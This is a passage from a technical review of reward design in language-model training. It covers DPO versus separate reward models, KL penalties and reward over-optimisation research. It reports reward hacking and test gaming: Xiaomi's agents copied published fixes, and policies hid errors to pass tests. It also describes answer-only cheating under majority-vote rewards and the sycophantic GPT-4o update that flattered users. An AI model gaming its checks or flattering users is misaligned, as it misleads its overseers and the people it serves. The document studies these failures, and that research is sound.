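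β ∇log π(y) = ∇r(y) − E[∇r(y′)]

where y′ is an answer sampled from the policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, the second term lowers the reward of answers that the policy writes too often. A comparison between y_w and y_l uses the difference

β [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)] = ∇r(y_w) − ∇r(y_l)

and the average over the policy's answers cancels. This is the same cancellation that spares DPO from computing Z(x). It means that neither route's loss contains any direct correction for answers outside the comparisons.

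If a reward model gives a high score to a strange kind of answer that no labeller has seen, reinforcement learning will make such answers more common, and more training on the old comparisons may not lower the score. Sampling from the policy reduces exposure bias only if the scores on those samples are right. A separate reward model may generalise well enough to score them correctly, as it did with the paraphrases, but its training does not test whether it does.

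The remedy for both routes is to have people judge what the current policy writes, then train again. On this view, learning from human feedback depends mainly on collecting the right labels quickly, and developers can use them to update a reward model or run another round of DPO. Ziegler and colleagues found a benefit from continuing to collect comparisons on Reddit posts, which supports this view. So does the proof that online DPO with fresh judgements can beat both routes when both networks are too weak.

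Swamy and colleagues improved a finished DPO policy without any new human labels, so the choice of route can still matter when the labels are fixed. Ziegler and colleagues varied the supply of labels but not the route, and neither study shows which of the two matters more. Finding out would require giving both routes the same budget for judging new answers.

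## What current training pipelines use as a reward

Having people judge every new batch of answers is slow and expensive, so developers have looked for scorers that need less human work. Most pipelines described in technical reports on open models still score fresh answers from the policy, but the scorer is now less often a scalar model fitted to human comparisons.

### From Llama 3 to MiMo

Meta used both a reward model and DPO to train Llama 3 (2024). It fitted the reward model to labellers' comparisons of answers, then used it to pick the best of several sampled answers to each prompt, as in best-of-n. Meta trained the policy to imitate those picks, then trained it on preference pairs with DPO. The reward model served as a filter, and Meta did not run PPO against it.

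The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory, trained the reasoning models in *Olmo 3* (2025) with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. AI2 found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than straight after supervised fine-tuning, so DPO serves here as preparation for reinforcement learning rather than a replacement for it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 procedure without the reinforcement learning, using 2.1 million demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 preference pairs for DPO.

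*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a later AI2 model whose chat training ends with DPO and includes no reinforcement learning. AI2 calls the chat version preliminary, so the omission is weak evidence that AI2 thinks DPO is enough.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) all describe supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and some form of distillation, in which one model learns from another. None of them describes a stage that trains the policy directly on preference pairs.

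| Report | Preference pairs train the policy directly? | What supplies the score | KL term towards the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Yes, through DPO | Learned scalar model, used to select samples | Implicit in DPO |
| *Olmo 3*, reasoning models | Yes, through DPO | Verifiable checks, after DPO | Implicit in the DPO stage |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | No | Verifiable checks, and a model judge with rubrics | Kept, but weak or absent in some domains |
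| *Olmo Hybrid*, chat version | Yes, through DPO | No separate scorer | Implicit in DPO |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | No | Verifiable checks, and the policy itself as a judge with rubrics | Settings close to earlier DeepSeek models |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | No | Verifiable checks, rubrics and model graders | None in the stated objective |

In V3.2, DeepSeek corrected the usual estimate of the KL divergence, which could give enormous weight to tokens that the policy had almost stopped producing. The company also found that a weak KL penalty, or none, could work better in domains such as mathematics.

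Xiaomi instead limits changes to the policy by leaving out of each update any token whose probability has moved too far since the policy generated it. At the start of training, the limits are a fifth and five times the original probability, and Xiaomi adjusts them as training goes on. These limits keep the policy close to its recent versions, as mirror descent does, but nothing in the objective keeps it close to the starting model.

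### Scores from a check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program produces the reward by testing an answer against a rule. In mathematics, the program may test whether an answer is symbolically equivalent to the known solution, as *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) explains. If the solution is one half, "1/2" and "0.5" both earn 1, and "0.6" earns 0. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) credits RLVR to a 2024 paper by Lambert and colleagues, which presented AI2's Tülu 3 models.

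Checks can also cover tasks with many acceptable answers. One task in *DeepSeek-V3.2* is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals that day must cost less than 350 yuan together, both restaurants need at least 4.0 stars, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. Checking a plan against these rules takes a few comparisons, although finding a valid plan takes a long search. A plan with an 850-yuan hotel, meals at 160 and 170 yuan in well-rated restaurants, and a 100-yuan ticket gets a reward of 1 if it also meets the other requirements. If the second meal costs 200 yuan instead, the meals total 360 yuan and the reward is 0.

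An AI agent, rather than a person, collected the data and wrote the task, a solution and the verification function. It then made the task harder step by step. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417. GRPO gets no training signal from a task that the policy never solves.

Software tests may miss a requirement or reject a valid solution that differs from the expected one. To find such errors, Xiaomi had a coding agent attempt each task four times and a second agent judge the attempts without relying on the test results. Xiaomi then reviewed the tasks where the second agent's judgments differed from the test results.

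Even a sound test can reward the wrong behaviour. Some of Xiaomi's agents were supposed to repair an old version of a program, but they downloaded a newer version and copied the published fix, which passed the tests. Xiaomi removed leaked solutions from the tasks, restricted network access, and used an agent to search for remaining shortcuts. During the final training run, a grader also gave a score of zero to attempts that it confirmed as cheating. These stayed below 2% of all attempts.

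Besides checks and models of human preferences, a reward can come from an outcome reward model or a process reward model. Both are separate networks that output numbers, but neither needs people to say which of two answers they prefer. According to Lambert, outcome reward models learn from answers labelled correct or incorrect and estimate, at each token, the probability that the answer will be correct. Lambert considers them fairly niche. Process reward models score each step of the reasoning.

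### Scores from a judge with a rubric

For answers that no program can check, developers now often use a language model with a rubric, a written list of criteria. Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of a break clause in a lease, in under 150 words. A rubric might contain three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the clause correctly | 5 | Yes |
| Mentions the notice period | 3 | Yes |
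| Stays under 150 words | 2 | No |

A simple way to turn the verdicts into a reward is to divide the weight of the criteria met by the total weight, which gives 8/10 = 0.8. If four sampled answers score 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, their mean is 0.7, and subtracting it from each score gives advantages of 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.2. The original GRPO then divides these by the standard deviation of the scores. *DeepSeek-V3.2* omits this step, so the size of the gaps between scores still affects the update.

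Xiaomi uses yes-or-no criteria of this kind for office tasks and assigns each one to a suitable scorer. A program would count the words in the example, and a language model would decide whether the definition is right. To find ambiguous criteria, Xiaomi checks whether the same judge gives the same answer each time and whether different judges agree. Judges can agree on a bad criterion, so a reviewing agent also reads attempts by stronger and weaker models and rewrites criteria that are too strict or too lenient.

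A pipeline can use preference data to write its reward rubric. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model receives a prompt and seven answers ranked from best to worst, then writes three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 5. The criteria stay fixed during reinforcement learning. The rankings thus shape the reward through written criteria that a developer can read and correct, whereas a scalar reward model stores what it learned in its parameters.

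The objection from cyclic preferences also applies to rubrics. A rubric's total is a single number, so it ranks answers in one consistent order even when people's preferences are cyclic. That order depends on the weights someone chose for accuracy and brevity.

DeepSeek has moved furthest from the older method. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company no longer uses scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify, because those models need extensive human annotation. Instead, the policy itself judges the answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and write together. DeepSeek says this gives robust scores with only a small, varied set of human annotations, but it reports no direct comparison with a scalar model.

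DeepSeek's policy judges its own answers, which removes the separate reward network, as DPO does. But the policy reasons about an answer before giving a verdict, so judging remains a distinct step. A model that makes a certain mistake when writing may overlook the same mistake when judging. Xiaomi's judge for office tasks is a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so its standards at least do not shift while the policy trains.

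### Combining tests and graders

A test treats all passing solutions alike, including clumsy ones. For some coding tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* therefore multiplies three numbers:

reward = test result × solution score × behaviour score

The reward is the product of three scores. The first is the test result, which is 0 or 1. A grading agent supplies the other two from a rubric written for the task, one for the quality of the code and one for how the policy went about the work. A passing solution with grader scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a reward of 0.72, and one with 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.30. A failing solution gets 0 whatever the grader's scores, so the grader can only affect the rewards of solutions that pass the test.

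For the other coding tasks, a grader compares all the attempts in a group and ranks the ones that passed. Suppose two of four attempts pass, so that each pass has an advantage of 0.5 and each failure has −0.5. If the grader gives the better solution a factor of 1 and the other a factor of 0.5, their advantages become 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying both by 4/3 restores their original total of 1, giving 0.67 and 0.33. An answer's weight therefore depends on which other answers the policy sampled, much as it does in self-play preference optimisation. Xiaomi also uses group comparisons for visual design, where fixed rules capture little of what makes a page attractive.

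Xiaomi compared coding runs with and without this ranking. Without it, the policy's attempts quickly grew longer and more of them hit the limit, which made it hard to keep raising the pass rate. Separate audits found that the policy also added speculative workarounds and hid errors to get past the tests. With the ranking, its changes tended to be smaller and easier to maintain. So grading added useful judgement that the tests lacked, although the comparison does not show whether a scalar reward model could have added it as well. Grading cost about $330,000, or 12.7% of the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model.

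### When the last stage has no reward

In DeepSeek's newest pipeline, no reward scores the final model's answers. The company first trains more than ten specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, using reinforcement learning. A single student then writes its own answers, and the specialists show it which next tokens they would have favoured. If π_i is specialist i and w_i its weight, the student π minimises

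Σ_i w_i KL(π ‖ π_i)

This stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for V3.2.

On-policy distillation resembles DAgger, in which a human expert corrects the learner's own actions, except that a specialist model replaces the expert and can give feedback on every token.

The rewards still influence the result through the specialists. Suppose that each specialist were the exact solution for its own reward r_i, with the same reference model and the same β, and that all of them advised on the same prompt with weights adding up to 1. The best student would then be

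π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(Σ_i w_i r_i(y)/β)

This is the exact solution for the weighted average of the rewards, even though nobody computed that average or gave it to the student. In practice, the student learns mainly from the specialist relevant to the task, and no specialist is an exact solution.

Xiaomi adds distillation after reinforcement learning, partly to cover tasks without a reliable reward, such as scientific research and developing long games. It trains the teachers for these tasks to imitate synthetic demonstrations instead of optimizing a scalar model of human preferences.

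### Reasons other than quality

The scores in current pipelines come from programs, rubrics and comparisons within a group, and the source changes with the task. This fits the view of the reward as a weight better than the claim that RLHF needs one lasting reward model. But an important part of the case for a separate reward still holds, because most of these pipelines use something other than the policy's probabilities to judge new answers, and AI2 found that reinforcement learning added gains after DPO.

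Popularity is weak evidence about which method is best, because developers also consider the labor and equipment each method requires. DeepSeek's stated objection to scalar reward models is that they require human annotation. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* lists what reinforcement learning needs besides the training program: a system to generate answers, another to verify them, and repeated transfers of new weights between machines. DPO avoids these requirements, so a laboratory without that equipment has a good reason to stop at DPO.

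The choice of tasks also matters. Coding made up 68% of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning tasks, and tests can score much of it. A company that trained models mainly for companionship or creative writing might still find human comparisons worth paying for. Habit may also play a part. AI2 and Xiaomi both build on GRPO, which came from DeepSeek, so the three recipes are not independent discoveries.

Using the policy's own model as a judge may have a technical advantage, because it avoids the mismatch between lines of models that hurt PPO in Malik and colleagues' experiment. But they tested scalar reward models, and that result may not hold for judges that reason in text. Xiaomi has released training environments, its training framework and a 9-billion-parameter model, so other researchers could replace its graders with a scalar reward model and measure the difference.

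### What closed laboratories leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their rewards. The documents released with their models mostly cover tests and safeguards, and describe the training in general terms. They typically do not disclose how much of the reward comes from people, model judges or automatic checks, whether preference pairs still train the policy directly, or whether the objective still includes a KL term.

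We can't infer a model's training reward from its benchmark scores, because models that learned from quite different rewards could still score similarly. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, Xiaomi reports similar scores for three companies' models: 71.9 for its own larger model, 74.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

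## What the KL penalty does when the reward is wrong

Textbooks usually justify the KL penalty as protection against a faulty reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, introduces it with the warning that a policy trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Yet some developers have dropped the penalty and still trained good models. Either something else restrains their policies, or their rewards are accurate enough that the policies need little restraint.

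In the exact solution, training changes the log-odds between two answers by the difference in their rewards divided by β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. A larger β makes that change smaller but never reverses it, so if the reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one, training raises the odds of the bad answer relative to the good one at every β.

Distance from the reference model still matters when the reward is wrong about answers that model rarely writes. Suppose the reference probabilities of A, B and C in the three-answer example are instead 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, and the measured rewards are still 0, 1 and 2. But C exploits a flaw in the reward model, and the true qualities are 0, 1 and −1.

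| β | KL from the reference model | Probability of C | Measured reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 0.58 | 1.56 | −0.16 |
| Approaching 0 | 4.6 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from A to B, which improves true quality. With a smaller β, most of the probability goes to C. The measured reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show that true quality has peaked.

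### A reward model in place of people

Finding the peak in a real system requires true scores for a very large number of answers, and human judgements are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" reward model, as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

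The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of KL(π ‖ π_ref). The gain in gold score followed two curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The fitted constants α and β have different values in each formula, and this β is not the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it.

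The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gain is α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues show their fitted constants only in plots, so the values used here, α = 1 and β = 0.25, are illustrative. With these values, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, and the gain there is 1. Best-of-n reaches that distance with about 150 samples. At d = 4, the gain is back to zero.

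For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is α − β log d − β, so the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d of about 7.4.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 55 | out of reach | 1.48 |
| 400 | out of reach | 0.02 |

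These invented constants reproduce two of the paper's findings: the gold score rose and fell over a much larger range of KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, and it reached a higher peak. A KL divergence of 10 nats can therefore be past the peak for best-of-n but short of it for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise.

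The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain because its slope is infinite at d = 0, where the researchers do not expect it to hold.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies did barely better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved the results, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

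One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it ranked a sentence about tornadoes highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, the top answer was a sentence describing a pothole as a structural vulnerability, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too. The curves measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model but leave out any gap between that model and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

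### Stopping early or starting again

Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues varied its strength in a separate set. At any distance from the starting model, the penalty increased the proxy score but produced no measurable gain in the gold score. It made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would, as the equivalence between ideal steps and a KL penalty predicts. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their settings. All the runs kept PPO's clipping, and they could not explain why clipping seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

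In this experiment, then, a penalty could hold the policy near the peak but could not raise the peak. Fresh labels might. If developers retrain the reward model k times and the policy covers a distance of d/k in each round, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of

β d log k

With the illustrative constants and d = 7.4, four rounds would add about 2.05 to the original 1.48. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be summed across rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption over repeated rounds.

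A larger set of comparisons should also let the policy move further before quality falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how much further. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain is at most

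σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, σ√(2K), has the same form as the earlier relation between reward and KL divergence for exact solutions. The second follows because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of m normal draws is only about σ√(2 log m) above the average. Once K reaches about log(pM), the data cannot support any further gain.

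More data therefore raises the maximum gain slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful distance from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and the maximum gain by only 37%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score closely followed √(log M), and growth proportional to M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. The theory assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about similar answers, but a reward model is useful because it generalises to them. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

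### Over-optimisation under DPO

Quality can still fall under DPO, even though DPO has no separately measured reward that could rise at the same time. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. They used three losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

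As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell under all three losses. With a weak penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so repeated training on the same comparisons cannot have caused the decline. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once. IPO kept the largest model closer to the reference model, with little or no over-optimisation, which is consistent with the argument for its fixed target.

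Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence. But a quadratic function of d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data support a rise and fall in win rate but are not enough to determine which formula describes it.

Longer answers explain part of the decline, since DPO tends to exaggerate a preference for length in the training data. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline. The usual training statistics did not predict it either. For models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons had no clear relation to the win rate.

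Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to answers missing from the comparisons, such as C in the example where labellers compared only A and B. A separate reward model can also misjudge such answers, but the error does no harm until the policy samples one. Under DPO, the score and the policy are the same object, so an error in the score is immediately an error in the policy.

### High scores close to the starting model

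Small distances were safe in the experiments above, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that they can be unsafe. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

The measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. The effect of the KL penalty depends largely on how often very large errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise. For example, the error is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks like 1/x³ and light-tailed if it shrinks like exp(−x).

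Suppose a policy is almost the same as the reference model but raises the total probability of answers whose error exceeds a high threshold t to 10/t. The error adds more than t to the measured reward of each of these answers, so the average measured reward rises by about 10 or more. The table shows the KL divergence this requires.

| Threshold t | Share of answers above it after the change | KL if the error has tail 1/x³ | KL if the error has tail exp(−x) |
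|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in measured reward incurs a smaller KL penalty as the threshold rises, and the penalty approaches zero. True quality hardly changes, because the policy behaves as before in almost every case and its rare new answers are no better than the old ones. Raising β does not help, because with a heavy-tailed reward the total Z in the formula for the exact solution is infinite at every β, so there is no best policy. A real language model has finitely many possible answers, so Z stays finite, but a few enormous errors in the reward could have nearly the same effect.

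Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are also independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty then raises true quality without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit. This can fail if the errors depend on quality. Suppose the reward model makes errors only on ordinary answers, with a quality between −1 and 1, and that those errors vary more widely than quality does. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to ordinary answers, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality.

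Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score too highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it could have missed worse errors.

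If reward models have light-tailed errors, the decline in Gao and colleagues' gold scores needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality are linked, in that whatever earns an undeserved score also tends to make the answer worse. The trick answer C in the example above is such a case.

A bounded reward, such as 0 or 1, cannot have a heavy tail, but a policy may still be able to exploit it while staying close to the reference model. Some methods train on problems without known solutions and reward the policy for agreeing with the majority of its own samples. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) shows that a token-by-token KL penalty is then smaller for changing only the final answer than for changing the reasoning. Suppose the reference model ends a solution with "7" 1% of the time. Always ending with "7" adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence and earns the full reward on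 every problem. Changing the reasoning by 0.05 nats per token over 1,000 tokens would add 50 nats. Relatedly, *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) finds that the penalty is large for long stretches of reasoning and small for the decision steps between them.

### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, and a logarithm grows slowly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose penalising the ratio itself. Averaged over the policy's own answers, it is

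C(π) = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

This equals 1 when the two models are identical. Apart from a constant and a scaling factor, it is the chi-squared divergence, which also measures how much one distribution differs from another.

The ratio is a better guide to how much a reward model's errors can hurt. Suppose a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference model's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the policy's answers is at most

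ε √C(π)

A policy with C = 4 can therefore at most double the error. KL divergence is a much weaker indicator of how much the error can grow. If a policy puts 99.8% of its probability on an answer that the reference model writes once in a million attempts, the KL divergence is only 13.8 nats, but √C is about 1,000. The same inequality rules out the heavy-tailed example above, where C would be about 100,000 at the first threshold. The inequality gives no protection against errors with infinite variance.

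To train with this penalty, Huang and colleagues change one line of DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces log(π/π_ref) in the loss with

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)

and limits how large the difference between the two answers' scores can become. The logarithm stays because, with a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy may give some answers zero probability, and the reward can then no longer be recovered from the policy.

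If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the exact solution under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's reference probability by as much as exp(R/β). The combined penalty limits this factor to about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limits are about 485 million and 21. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a score of 1 to an answer with a reference probability of one in a million, and 0 to everything else. The best policy then writes that answer 99.8% of the time under the KL penalty and about 0.002% of the time under the combined penalty.

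The stronger penalty also slows real improvements. In the original three-answer example with β = 1, it raises the probability of C from 0.10 to only 0.18, compared with 0.34 under the KL penalty. Developers can lower β to compensate, but this also increases the risk from errors in the reward.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with n comparisons and a well-chosen β, χPO falls short of any other policy π* by an amount proportional to √(C(π*)/n). The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy whose typical answers the data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every possible policy. Adding a supervised term to DPO, which prevented the drop in refusals described earlier, gives the same guarantee only under an assumption that language models do not meet.

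The proof for χPO also rests on demanding assumptions, namely that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the network can represent the best policy. The bound contains a factor of exp(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5, so it may be too loose to be informative for a training run of realistic size. The penalty addresses only errors caused by too few comparisons in the right places. If labellers consistently prefer a fault, a reward model can learn that preference perfectly, and measuring coverage will not reveal the problem.

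### Reasoning models without a KL penalty

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a KL penalty. The training data was 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A program gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a penalty for excessive length. The paper argues that a model learning to reason at length may have to move far from its starting point, so the KL penalty is unnecessary. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from near 0% to 50%. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model with twice as many steps.

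So reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can work well. But none of the reported comparisons isolates the effect of removing the penalty, so they don't show whether it helped. An ordinary GRPO run scored 30%, and the paper attributes the improvement over that to other changes, such as discarding problems on which the samples are all right or all wrong.

*DAPO* also keeps PPO's clipping, so some restraint remained. In early experiments, the policy lost variety and gave nearly identical answers to some problems. Clipping contributed to this. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update, while a token that already has a probability of 0.9 faces no effective limit. *DAPO* loosened the upper limit to 28%, and variety increased.

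*UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, also removes the KL term. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) instead addresses lost variety by restoring a comparison with the base model, using divergences that penalise the policy for dropping answers the base model would give. Dymetman points out that without the KL term, the objective does not depend on the starting model, so nothing in it prevents the policy from losing abilities that the reward does not test.

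This risk may be smaller than it seems. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) finds that models forget less with online reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, at similar performance on the new task. The paper's explanation is that many policies can solve a task, and online reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model in KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from that model, depending on the demonstrations.

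Ideal steps with a verifiable reward illustrate why. They move the policy towards the starting model with its wrong answers removed. If the starting model is right with probability A, the KL divergence from it approaches log(1/A), the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. For A = 0.3, that is 1.2 nats. A policy that always gives one particular correct answer, which the starting model gives with probability 0.01, would be 4.6 nats away. Actual gradient steps can move the policy further than ideal steps do.

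*RL's Razor* and *DAPO* could both be right about how far the policy moves, although they seem to conflict. If the starting model almost never succeeds, as on AIME, even the closest successful policy may be far away. For example, if the starting model's probability of success, A, is one in a million, a policy that always succeeds must have a KL divergence of at least 13.8 nats from the starting model.

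However, staying close to the starting model helps only if the reward is right. The policy that ends every solution with "7" is also close to its starting model. If training tends to find the nearest policy with a high reward, it will favour cheating whenever cheating takes a smaller change than solving the problem.

The double dissociation argument includes the claim that reinforcement learning without divergence minimisation produces degenerate text. These results support a weaker claim, that prolonged optimisation of a faulty reward eventually damages quality unless something limits the optimisation. Gao and colleagues' policies improved before they got worse, even with a faulty learned reward and no KL penalty.

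Clipping only ties the policy to its recent versions and does not define a target distribution, which the Bayesian account requires. This counts against a reply Korbak and colleagues could make, that clipping is divergence minimisation in another form. It is unclear how much of DAPO's success came from its accurate reward. Finding out would require training the same model on a learned reward and on a verifiable one, each with and without the KL penalty.

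### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

A failure in a deployed product shows how a change in the reward can matter more than how far the policy moves. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained the failure in the post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

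According to that post, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this reward, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

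OpenAI's explanation concerns the mix of rewards, and the post does not discuss a KL penalty. A calculation suggests why adjusting one might not have been enough. Suppose the reference model gives a frank answer and a flattering one with equal probability. The main signal scores the frank answer 1 and the flattering one 0, while users' ratings score the frank answer 0 and the flattering one 1.5. If the two rewards are added, the exact solution gives the flattering answer 99% of the time with β = 0.1, 62% with β = 1 and 52% with β = 5. No value of β makes flattery less common than before training. Halving the weight on users' ratings makes it less common at every β, because the frank answer then has the higher total.

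## Does the trained model aim at reward?

OpenAI's explanation of the sycophantic update covers the rewards but not what the model learned. Training may have strengthened a habit of agreeing with people, or the model may have learned to predict what would earn a thumbs-up and write that. Both would have scored equally well, so no one could have told them apart from the ratings. If the raters' tastes changed, a habit would persist, whereas a model that predicted ratings would adapt as soon as it learned of the new tastes.

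### Three meanings of "target"

When people call reward the target of training, they can mean that training increases it, that it describes what the designers want, or that the trained model has it as a goal, and none of these claims implies another.

Training can increase a quantity without producing a model that aims at it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin. The agent learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been, rather than to look for the coin. Similarly, an enormous table of answers and probabilities would satisfy the KL-regularised objective exactly without having any goals.

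The reward that training increases can also differ from what the designers want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. For example, labellers who care about accuracy may prefer answers with references, because references usually accompany accurate answers. A reward model that learns this preference will also give high scores to answers with invented references.

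A model could aim to please its scorer but be wrong about what the scorer prefers. Reward would then be its goal, but its efforts would not raise the reward that training measures.

### Turner's argument

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not in general produce models that aim at reward. He limits the claim to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the reward only scales each change to the weights. The network's input is the prompt and its own text, and the reward arrives after the answer is complete. Training therefore strengthens whatever computation produced a rewarded action, whether or not that computation involved reward.

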